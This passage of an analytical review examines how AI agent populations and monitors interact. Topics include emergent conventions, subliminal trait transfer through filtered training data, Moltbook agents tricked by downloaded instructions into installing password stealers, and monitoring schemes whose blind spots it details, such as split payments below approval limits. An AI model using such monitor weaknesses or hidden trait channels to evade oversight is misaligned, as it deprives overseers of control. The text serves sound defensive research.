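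This suggests an ecosystem indicator, meaning a number computed over many systems. A monitor can divide the observed variance of hourly failures by the variance expected if agents failed independently. The ratio is 1 for independent agents, about 11 when *ρ* is 0.01, and 1,000 when every failure has the same cause. Calculating this ratio requires only time-stamped counts, so firms could contribute without sharing prompts. But a high ratio doesn't identify the cause, since a cloud outage or a holiday rush could also make unrelated agents fail together.

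The ratio is also of little use before the first shared failure. A flaw that causes failures on 1% of days has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing none in the first hundred days. Until one occurs, a monitor has to rely on measuring how much the agents depend on the same models. One measure is the chance that two agents picked at random run on the same model, which is the sum of all the *sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is the share of agents that run on model *i*. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, this is 44%. Computing it requires a register of which agents use which models, and the result is only a rough guide to the risk of shared failure. Two agents on the same model may have instructions different enough that they don't fail together, and two models with different names may have inherited the same flaw.

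### Conventions that no agent started with

The clearest evidence for interaction comes from a laboratory game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli set up populations of 24 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a population. Every population consisted of copies of one model, which was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

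Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, and three of the four did so by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents took about as long. Which letter they chose is more interesting than the convergence itself, which isn't very surprising because the game rewards matching.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A. Individual agents shared a strong preference for A from the start, so a test of one agent would have predicted the outcome. The researchers then offered only Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no statistically significant preference between the two, but the populations still tended to settle on M.

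Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with chance, but 56.3% in their third. Much of this shift towards M came from how agents responded to two failures in a row. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Once M became slightly more common, agents that played it succeeded more often, and agents almost always repeated a successful choice.

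The researchers also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They added agents that always played the other letter and found the smallest share that could convert the rest. It ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such minority. Comparable experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

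A monitor that checked each message separately would have found only a letter and a short reason for choosing it, neither of which it would have flagged. Testing one agent before deployment would not have helped much either, since 10,000 first choices sampled from Llama 3.1 showed no significant bias. A monitor that compared agents could have detected the convergence from their choices alone. If *pᵢ* is the share of agents choosing letter *i*, the entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, falls from 3.3 bits when ten letters are equally popular to zero when every agent chooses the same one. The same calculation works for prices, but it is much harder for free text because the monitor must first decide which messages count as the same choice. Entropy also reaches zero whether the agents settle on A or on M, so it can't distinguish a shared preference from a convention.

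Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are emergent. They object that the simulation narrows an agent's options to the matching word after a success, which makes repetition trivial. They also suspect that the training data includes descriptions of such games and that the models are reproducing the expected result. To check, they described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move, but fewer predicted how the whole population would converge.

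In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models treated the game as having only two players. If every agent kept using the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. They add that leakage does not explain the collective bias or how minorities overturn a convention. Their point about the bias is convincing, because nothing in the literature on coordination games favours M over Q.

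For a regulator, it may not matter much whether the models had read about the game. If shops' agents formed a cartel, buyers would overpay even if the agents had learned how to do it from economics textbooks. It matters more for prediction, since behaviour copied from the literature might not appear in a market that nobody has written about. The narrow setting is probably a bigger limitation. The agents were identical copies that chose single letters and were explicitly rewarded for agreeing. Most of the AI ecosystem consists of populations of different models, which the original paper leaves to future work.

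### Traits that pass through training data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data that doesn't appear to contain it. The effect is known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
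2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen for several more. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, 50.4% did in the most favourable setting with Qwen's default instructions.

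A monitor of the training data would have seen thousands of lists of numbers that had already passed a filter, but the lists still carry a trace of the trait. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect depends on places in the lists where the teacher and the student would have predicted different numbers. Leaving those places out of the training removes the effect, but finding them requires both models, so a monitor with only the data could not do it.

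Nief and colleagues also show that the effect is fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, a cheap and common method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *W*₀ is a table of the model's original weights, *B* and *A* are much thinner tables that training fills in, *α* sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. In the wolf experiment, 1% of answers mentioned wolves at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

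There is therefore good evidence that, in small open-weight models, the effect is an artefact of LoRA. The evidence is weaker for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the effect is an artefact, it could turn up often in practice because LoRA is so widely used. But Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results don't show whether a tendency to overcharge would pass between models as easily as these preferences.

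The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with none, not far above its rate before training. An inspector who tested the student without the prompt might have concluded that it had inherited almost nothing. To check for inherited traits, a monitor needs to know which models trained on which outputs, and to test them under the instructions they will have in use.

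### What Moltbook showed

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, let researchers look for collective behaviour outside the laboratory. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on its owner's computer. Their posts were public, so *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* could draw on more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Few monitors will ever have such a complete public record of agents talking to one another, yet researchers still disagree about what happened there.

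Some of the best-known figures also changed as people repeated them. De Mooy, citing an analysis by Jing Wang, writes that 93% of posts received no response. The figure probably comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which studied the first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of *comments* received no reply. Of the posts, 94.6% received at least one comment, half of them within 24 seconds. The agents therefore responded quickly to posts but rarely continued the conversation, whereas De Mooy's version implies that they ignored most posts.

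De Mooy also cites a ratio of 88 agents to each human owner. The figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes finding the platform's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 owners. Nobody could have worked out the ratio from the public posts. The ratio is based on registrations, which anyone could create by the million with a simple program, and many of the registered agents never posted. Holtz found only 6,159 agents that had posted or commented in the first days.

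#### How much did people direct?

Humans could post to Moltbook directly by sending the command that an agent would send. They could also write a file called SOUL.md that told their agent how to behave. Cohney (2026) notes in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* that an owner could use this file to describe a whole religion for the agent to found. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz, who called the site "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Cohney thinks people were probably behind the most viral posts, but much of the rest of the activity was more organic.

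In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent acting without human prompting should post at regular intervals and that prompting would disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those with values above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), with the rest in between. These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82% had posted too little to classify.

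The method treats regular timing as a sign of autonomy, which is doubtful. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time, with no human involvement. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *q*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the time. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls into the unclear group. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour outage among twenty intervals, scores about 1.5 unless the analyst removes the gap. Conversely, a person who schedules advertisements at fixed times would count as autonomous.

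Li had no accounts whose true operators were known, so the main check was a shutdown of the site, which Li says lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and Li takes this to mean that human-run accounts returned first. But the paper also says that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did, to explain a high share of regular accounts over the days after the reopening. Every agent needed new credentials after the reopening, so the order of return may mainly reflect how closely owners were paying attention. The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of classifiable accounts that posted irregularly.

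Li's evidence of coordination between accounts is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the initial period, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their texts were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a monitor looking for copied messages would probably have missed them. Comparing comment times across accounts exposed them easily, though it could not show whether one person ran all four.

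Li also looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, hostility to humans and a religion called Crustafarianism. None of the six first appeared in a post from an account with clearly regular timing. One theme, the habit of writing about "my human", had a simpler explanation, because the platform's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A single file can lead thousands of agents to adopt the same phrase, which may be mistaken for a culture.

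#### Did the agents influence one another?

Even basic measures of interaction vary between studies. Holtz reports that 19.7% of the links between agents were reciprocal, meaning that both agents had replied to each other. Li reports 1.09%. Much of the gap may come from missing data. If a study records each link with probability *c*, it also records each reverse link with probability *c*, so it measures only *c* times the true reciprocity. Li had complete threads for 11.6% of comments. At that rate, a true reciprocity of 19.7% would appear as 2.3%. The comparison is rough because Li did not sample at random and counted only comments on posts, while Holtz also counted replies to comments. But it shows how a monitor with partial coverage could greatly underestimate how much agents interact.

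There is also a more direct disagreement. De Mooy repeats the claim that the agents show "profound individual inertia". Li, Li and Zhou (2026) use very similar wording in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They represented each post as an embedding and tracked how the posts changed over time. The site's average content soon stabilised, while individual posts remained diverse. Agents did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they exchanged comments with, and Li, Li and Zhou attribute the agents' drift to the underlying model or the initial prompt.

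*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. Hostile early posts made conflict more likely in later replies.

Some of these findings are compatible, because an agent can adopt a community's format without changing what it writes about. The claims about feedback are harder to reconcile. One possible explanation is that owners could also see the upvotes. If an owner noticed a popular post and told the agent to write more like it, the record would appear to show the agent responding to a social reward. Hostility in a thread is also hard to interpret, since a provocative topic could prompt hostile replies from agents that were not responding to one another. The public record contains posts and their times but not the owners' instructions, so more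 posts of the same kind would not settle the question.

### Telling the causes apart

A sceptic could reply that most supposed collective behaviour can be explained by individual prompts and models. Moltbook gives this view considerable support. *Form Without Function* (2026) compared behaviour before and after changes to the platform's instructions. Posting volume, comment rates and spam shifted overnight when a hard constraint changed, so the paper attributes them to the instructions. It attributes the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary, which persisted throughout, to the models. It also found that agents hardly ever argued and that votes carried little information. De Mooy herself accepts that Moltbook does not yet demonstrate emergent coordination.

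She argues that the site caused harm at the level of the ecosystem anyway. The exposed database is a weaker example of this, because it was an ordinary security failure at one company, which Wiz found within minutes by browsing the site. The malicious add-ons that spread among OpenClaw agents fit her argument better. Cohney describes agents that downloaded instructions for a task and ended up installing software that stole their owners' passwords. When one agent's post can lead another to do this, the harm spreads through their interaction, even if they don't otherwise adapt to each other. A content monitor can detect this kind of interaction because the harmful instruction has to appear in a message or a file.

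The conventions experiment is harder for the sceptic to explain away, but its result can still be partly reduced to the behaviour of single agents. The tilt towards M came from how Llama 3.1 responds to certain histories, and the researchers exposed it by giving those histories to single agents. An evaluator could in principle have found it before any agents interacted, but Simon's practical difficulty of inferring the whole from its parts grows quickly with the number of letters. Two letters and a memory of five rounds give 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories to test, while ten letters with the same memory give 100⁵, or ten billion.

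The reduction also doesn't remove the need to look across systems. If one instruction file or model causes thousands of agents to act alike, a monitor still has to notice the pattern and trace it to its source. The sceptic's argument does change which explanation to test first. A regulator who suspects collusion among the twenty shops should check whether they share a model before investigating their exchanges.

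Experiments can separate the causes more reliably than records can. The shops could run copies of their agents on the same enquiries without any information about rivals' prices. If the copies still quoted high, the cause would be the models, the instructions or the shops' costs. If their quotes fell, interaction would be the likelier explanation. Replacing Model B in some of the copies would then help to distinguish the model's effect from the other causes.

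| Cause | Ecosystem indicator | Data it needs | Result of an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Variance of simultaneous failures; concentration of agents on each model | Time-stamped counts from many firms; a register of models in use | Pattern survives without contact; changes when the shared model or instruction changes |
| Interaction | Entropy of agents' choices; time gaps between accounts | Comparable actions from many agents, in order | Pattern weakens or disappears without contact |
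| Inheritance | Similarity between models on the same tests | Training records; access to both models under their usual instructions | Pattern survives a change to a related model; weakens with an unrelated one |

The results may be harder to interpret when several causes combine. Interaction can amplify a slight tendency that all the agents share, as it did with M, and the pattern then disappears if either contact stops or the model changes. Agents may also still remember a price they learned from their rivals before the experiment began. Withholding new information will not erase that price, so the experimenters would have to clear the agents' memory as well.

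An outside monitor mostly can't run these experiments. A shop can run copies of its own agent but not of its rivals', and a model provider can change Model B but can't see the shops' stock or costs. Outsiders can sometimes use changes that happen for other reasons, as *Form Without Function* did with Moltbook's instructions. That worked because the posts were public and one platform set the rules for everyone. In a market of private agents, a monitor would need firms to report when they switch models or rewrite instructions, as well as what their agents did afterwards.

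## Proposals for adaptive monitoring of the whole ecosystem

Adaptive monitoring systems revise their own indicators, thresholds or rules in response to the data they collect. The main proposals for applying this approach to AI either give exact formulas for judging risk in one AI system at a time, or cover the whole ecosystem and leave the formulas for later work.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed plan for the whole ecosystem. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is an AGI alone. It proposes that agents deal with one another inside a purpose-built market, where monitors can follow the transactions. The plan is for a future network. Today,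 as Reid and colleagues found, organisations rarely design several agents to coordinate.

The formulas come from two other papers. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) presents RiskGate, a program that decides whether an agent may take its next action. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes a probabilistic model that estimates which parts of an AI system cause its risk.

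Any such scheme has to settle what it senses, how it turns signals into a judgement, what action follows, and what it revises afterwards.

### What the monitors would sense

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent could trade only after registering a cryptographic ID tied to a verified legal owner. Its transactions and decisions would go into a ledger that nobody can alter. Agents would reach the outside world only through channels that the market's operator defines and watches. Monitors would track transactions, dependencies, information flows and use of computing power. If the car seat purchase took place in such a market, one ledger would hold the dealings between all three firms, and an investigator would not have to join separate logs.

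This works only for agents that join, because the ordinary web has no point of entry where an operator could require an ID. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks could put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive, and they suggest safety certificates that would let these agents charge more. They also acknowledge a "leakage problem": the market is valuable because its agents can affect the real world, but harm can escape through every channel that lets them do so.

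They argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators would deal with visible exchanges rather than an opaque process inside one system. But the market's rules make those exchanges visible, so the argument doesn't apply to agents that trade outside the market.

De Mooy proposes requiring developers to disclose which other models' outputs they used in training, and to document their own models' recurring patterns of conversation, reasoning and refusal. This would help to identify traits that one model inherited from another. For example, a register of models' lineage would show whether the models behind all twenty expensive shops descended from Model B.

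The proposal assumes that developers know what they trained on. That is reasonable when a developer deliberately trains on another model's answers, but less reasonable for text gathered from the web, because AI-generated content remains difficult to detect and keep out of training data, according to Kolt and colleagues.

A third approach starts from the connections between systems. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) proposes "Complex Systems AI Governance", based on his research into why engineering students drop out of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. His framework, CAPIRE, represents the curriculum as a graph, with courses as points and prerequisites as arrows. The longest chain has fourteen courses and takes at least seven semesters, so a student who fails an early course on it may fall behind in everything that follows. A list of courses and their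 failure rates would not show this. Paz argues that sorting AI systems into risk categories, as the European Union does, has the same limitation, and that regulators should map how the systems depend on one another. However, the university could draw its graph from its own rulebook, and regulators have no comparable document for AI systems.

CAPIRE also sorts data by when it becomes available: before students enter, when they enter, and while they study. Early versions predicted dropout impressively well because they used information that arrived after the university would have to act. Once Paz removed it, the predictions became less accurate but more useful. The same mistake would be easy to make with agents. A fraud monitor would do very well in tests if its data included whether the buyer later asked for a refund, but the payment service doesn't have that information when it decides whether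 to release the money.

The proposals with formulas need less data, and all of it comes from one system. RiskGate uses counts of an agent's tool calls and the outcomes of its transactions. CENTRY uses everything the system receives (*xₜ*) and everything it does (*aₜ*) at each time *t*, but no information about its inner workings. Banerjee and Raju assume that these inputs and actions can be observed. The firm that runs the shopping agent could observe nearly all of them, but a consumer regulator could not.

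### How signals become a judgement

#### A margin for unobserved risk

Marín and Chaudhary start from the observation that an agent can have permission for everything it does and still become unsafe, because its behaviour drifts or because harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful whole. Their rule allows an action only if

*S*(*x*) ≥ *B̂*(*x*) + *ε*, where *B̂*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *SB*(*x*) + *RG*(*x*).

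Here *x* is the proposed action together with the monitor's current statistics on behaviour. *S*(*x*) is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, given the evidence the monitor has. *B̂*(*x*) is an estimated upper bound on the risk that the monitor cannot observe directly, and *ε* is a safety margin. The bound has three parts:

- *U*(*x*), uncertainty, is the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern.
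- *SB*(*x*), structural bias, is the risk that the governance system treats some groups of people worse than others, even if each decision looks correct.
- *RG*(*x*), the reality gap, is the risk that an action is harmless by itself but belongs to a harmful series.

Suppose the shopping agent proposes to pay $150 for a car seat, and all these quantities range from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented. Of the agent's last 96 actions, 89 were normal. The method adds a small count to each possible outcome so that a short record doesn't produce extreme estimates. With four outcomes and one extra count for each, *S* = (89 + 1)/(96 + 4) = 0.90. Let *U* = 0.05, *SB* = 0.02, *RG* = 0.10 and *ε* = 0.15. The right-hand side is 0.32, which is less than *S*, so the payment goes through.

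Now suppose the firm requires human approval for payments above $200, and the agent has already sent the same shop two payments of $150 within the hour. A third payment looks like an attempt to split up a large sum, so *RG* rises to 0.70. The right-hand side becomes 0.92, and the monitor blocks the payment, although the payment is the same as before.

RiskGate estimates each part with a different statistic. For drift, it compares the recent distribution *p* of an agent's tool calls or transaction outcomes with a reference distribution *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

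*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*k*) log₂[*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*)].

If an agent's tool calls are usually 70% searches, 20% messages and 10% payments, and the recent figures are 60%, 20% and 20%, the divergence is 0.067 bits. RiskGate sets its alarm threshold by simulating an agent that hasn't changed and finding the divergence that chance alone would exceed only 0.5% of the time. For these three tools and 200 recent calls, the threshold is roughly 0.04 bits, so RiskGate would block this agent whether an attacker had taken control or shoppers had started buying for the holidays.

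To detect bias, RiskGate compares how often it blocks each group with how often it blocks everyone else. It raises an alert if the gap exceeds 25 percentage points and is statistically significant. It also checks sequences of actions for four known patterns of fraud, including repeated transfers below an approval limit and money that moves in a circle.

These statistics have no common unit. *S* is a probability, drift is in bits, bias is a gap between two percentages, and a sequence either matches a pattern or doesn't. RiskGate runs a series of checks instead of carrying out the addition in the rule, and several of these checks can block the action on their own. It also computes a separate "viability index" to track the general condition of the system. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that this index is not equal to *S* − *B̂*. The rule is therefore more a way to organise the checks than a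 formula that anyone could test directly. Marín and Chaudhary also call it a conjecture that three kinds of risk are enough, and accept that deceptive agents, for example, may require further terms.

#### Hidden risks and budgets

Banerjee and Raju want a monitor to estimate where risk comes from as well as how large it is. They define risk as expected harm,

*R* = Σ *L*(*ω*)*p*(*ω*),

where *ω* is a possible outcome, *L*(*ω*) is the harm it does and *p*(*ω*) is its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shopping agent overpays by $10 in 5% of purchases, orders an unwanted second seat for $150 in 1%, and loses $1,000 to fraud in 0.1%. Its risk is $0.50 + $1.50 + $1.00 = $3.00 per purchase.

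CENTRY divides this risk among the system's datasets, hardware and models, and gives each a budget. Suppose the budgets are $1, $1 and $2, and the estimated risks are $0.50, $0.20 and $2.30. The total risk of $3 is within the overall budget of $4, but the models exceed their $2 budget, so CENTRY would try to reduce their risk. It aims to keep every component within its budget over a set period with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the chance of failure the operator will tolerate.

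Nobody can observe the component risks directly, so CENTRY infers them from behaviour. In each cycle, it predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the real one is, infers hidden states that could explain the surprise, and updates its model. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that CENTRY assigned to what happened. An event with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

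The hidden state has a fast part, which follows the ordinary flow of interactions, and three slow parts for the component risks. One strange price should mostly affect the fast part, while weeks of strange prices should shift one of the slow parts. This assumes that component risks change more slowly than interactions do, which could be false if a developer replaced Model A overnight.

The three risks may also be hard to tell apart. An agent that misjudges prices because of bad data could send the same messages as one with a bad model, and Banerjee and Raju do not claim that behaviour alone can identify the source. They propose a database that links behaviour to causes, using evidence from experiments, audits and incident investigations. The database would probably be small at first, so early estimates of where the risk lies would depend heavily on experts' initial ratings of each component.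 Interactions between several AI systems are not one of the three components, though Banerjee and Raju say users could add them.

#### Judging a population

Tomašev and colleagues list indicators for monitoring a whole market but don't set thresholds for them. These include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group holding an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. Monitors would also search the graph of which agents deal with each other for "intelligence cores", which are stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. A group that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone might be an early form of AGI. Existing methods for finding such groups come from research on human social networks. Tomašev and colleagues expect researchers will need to extend these methods because agents can disappear, copy themselves or act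 through proxies.

No single indicator would be enough. If the twenty shops' agents fell into a runaway exchange of offers, the number of transactions would jump, but if they drifted to the same high price, that number might not change. The monitor would then need another tool from the same proposal, which checks for signs of price-fixing among supposedly independent agents.

De Mooy proposes that regulators or a consortium check whether models are becoming more alike. But similarity can be good or bad. In one of her scenarios, models copy one another's habit of giving confident, technocratic answers to political questions, and in another they copy a habit of admitting uncertainty. A measure of similarity would rise in both, so the monitoring body would also need to decide which habits should spread.

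Paz thinks regulators should ask how an intervention would change the ecosystem, not only how risky each system is. In the student research, he estimated causal effects with double machine learning. This method predicts both the outcome and the suspected cause from background variables, then examines how the unexplained parts relate. The method can handle many background variables, but only if someone has recorded them, which was the problem with the shop's stock levels.

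CAPIRE also divides students into five types, because averages can hide which people a policy helps. Support in early courses helps students who struggle at the start, but those who become exhausted after several good semesters need changes to the curriculum. Similarly, a ban on disclosing deadlines might lower prices only at shops whose agents respond to deadlines.

### What action follows

When RiskGate finds a problem, it can block the agent's action before it takes effect. An automatic controller can also tighten the thresholds for later actions and, as a last resort, stop the agent. CENTRY can restrict which datasets, hardware or models a system uses, but it does not choose the system's next action. Both designs depend on the monitor's operator having this kind of control. The firm behind the shopping agent has it, but a regulator who follows thousands of firms usually doesn't.

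In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, automatic circuit breakers would respond to anomalies in steps. In an invented example, agents normally make 1,000 offers a minute. At 3,000, the market might raise the transaction fee, at 6,000 it might limit the fastest agents, and at 20,000 it might pause all non-essential activity. Trading would return to normal only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

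Other measures would apply all the time. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with messages. An agent that added redundant text to a shared database would pay a larger fee, because such text makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before high-stakes work, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

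Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any one of these defences to be sufficient, so they rely on several layers whose failures are largely uncorrelated. Four layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But if 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all four share, at least 100 times as many get through. The proposal uses AI systems as overseers, judges and testers, so the layers could easily share a weakness if the same model did all of these jobs.

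A company that acts against one product may have little effect on the ecosystem. De Mooy gives the example of OpenClaw, the program behind most of the agents on Moltbook. When early versions with security problems spread, Anthropic demanded that OpenClaw's creator rename it and cut any association with Claude. He did, but the software kept spreading among developers. De Mooy would instead treat uniformity as a risk to the whole system and require developers, particularly those who sell to governments, to show that they use varied training sources, evaluators and alignment strategies. This could reduce shared failures over several years, but it would not stop one that had already begun.

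Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act earlier, on weaker evidence, when a harm could spread exponentially, because delay then multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions often grows only linearly. For example, regulators might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, instead of waiting for the final report.

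Suppose early tests suggest a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a popular shopping agent. If the flaw is real, it affects ten firms today and will cost each affected firm $1,000. Fixing it now costs $100,000, and waiting for solid evidence takes ten days. If the number of affected firms doubles every day, it will reach 10,240, with losses of $10.24 million. The expected loss is 5% of that, or $512,000, so the fix is worth making now. If the number grows by ten a day, it will reach 110, with losses of $110,000. The expected loss is then only $5,500, so waiting is better.

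The evidence that the flaw exists is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how the flaw spreads. An early estimate of the growth rate could be one of the most useful things a monitor produces, but it is hard to make because 20 firms would be affected after one day in either case. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how connected the affected systems are, which a regulator might know before any growth is visible. They also expect that manual oversight won't keep up, and that regulators may need automated oversight despite its shortcomings.

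### What is revised afterwards

RiskGate's controller can tighten its thresholds but never loosen them, so that an attacker cannot provoke it into weakening its defences. The drawback is that the effects of false alarms accumulate. If one false alarm a month caused the controller to tighten a threshold by 5%, the threshold would fall to 54% of its original level within a year, and a person would have to restore it.

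Marín and Chaudhary also include a learning algorithm that chooses among several drift thresholds based on past results, which gives the system a slower way to relax. The algorithm gains 1.5 points for catching an anomaly and loses 1 for missing one. It gains 0.5 for allowing a normal action and loses 2 for blocking one. They present this as a cautious design that prefers false alarms to missed anomalies. But the right decision is 2.5 points better than the wrong one in both cases, so an algorithm that maximised its score would block an action only if it was more likely than not to be anomalous, which isn't cautious when fraud is rare and expensive. The algorithm may also learn slowly, because a fraud investigation can take months to establish whether a decision was right.

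CENTRY updates its estimates after every interaction, but it stores each inferred cause as a provisional record, which becomes a training example only if later evidence supports it. Without this check, CENTRY could be trained on its own guesses as if they were facts.

Tomašev and colleagues propose varying the conditions that trigger an intervention and keeping them secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. They would also keep testing the market for weaknesses and recertify agents as the tests improve.

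In a comparison of governance frameworks, Kolt and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviews its AI risk framework regularly. The European Union's AI Act is hard to amend, but officials can change some provisions through secondary rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easier to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For Kolt and colleagues, adaptive rules must respond to new information while preserving their overall goals, so being easy to change is not enough to make a rule adaptive.

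Paz would test a revision in simulation before adopting it. CAPIRE simulates students who choose courses and decide whether to continue, using rules fitted to real behaviour. In these simulations, better teaching and looser enrolment rules had modest effects on their own and much larger ones after the university shortened the chains of prerequisites. Removing barriers without improving students' preparation could make degrees take longer without reducing dropout.

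A regulator could use simulated shops in the same way to test a ban on disclosing deadlines, but would have to specify how the shops react. Matching past data would not prove those reactions right. In the earlier car seat example, two different kinds of shop produced the same average prices. Paz accepts that a good match shows only that the assumed mechanisms are plausible.

### How much testing there has been

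Marín and Chaudhary have built RiskGate as a software library, but they report no measured detection rates, false alarms or delays. They work through two invented attacks by hand.

In the first example, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each below a $5,000 approval limit. Drift stays near 0.002 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085, and the viability index barely changes. The check for sequences blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has left the account. By the paper's definition, the pattern is already complete at the third transfer, so a working system might stop the attack sooner.

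In the other, a lending system gradually starts to block more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the gap between the group and everyone else is 15.6 percentage points, on its way to a limit of 25. The viability index is a weighted average of margins for drift, bias and stability:

0.5 × 0.960 + 0.3 × 0.376 + 0.2 × 0.833 ≈ 0.76.

The average margin is falling by 0.000624 per application, so RiskGate forecasts that it will reach zero after about 1,219 more applications. In the example, the gap would pass its limit after only 181 more. The forecast is later because healthy margins for drift and stability raise the average. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but it isn't cautious to predict the danger too late.

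The controller still intervenes at application 300, 108 applications before a standard significance test would have raised an alarm. It intervenes because the gap has passed a lower target that the operator chose, not because of the forecast. At that point, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. A lower target gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and the example can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

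Marín and Chaudhary also compare RiskGate's design with eleven failures that researchers documented in a live laboratory with AI agents. They rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. Coverage is low for collaboration between agents because RiskGate keeps a separate record for each agent. They leave a version for several interacting agents to future work. They also quote an 81.5% reduction in drift, but that figure comes from another researcher's simulation of different methods.

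Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with an illustrative example and with theorems on matters such as false alarms, detection delays and whether risks stay within budget. The theorems hold under stated assumptions, and their practical value depends on whether the estimated risks match the real ones.

Paz has the most evidence from real data, but it concerns university students. He argues that the methods should transfer because universities and the AI ecosystem share five properties, including feedback loops and strategic adaptation. Financial markets and ant colonies also have feedback loops, but a method that works for one won't necessarily work for the other. The university had detailed records of its students over many years and knew every rule they faced. No monitor of the AI ecosystem has comparable information, and Paz notes that the two domains differ in how easily researchers can observe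 outcomes.

The other proposals are still only descriptions. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice, and neither De Mooy nor Kolt and colleagues test the policies and principles they propose.

The table compares the proposals with the six premises.

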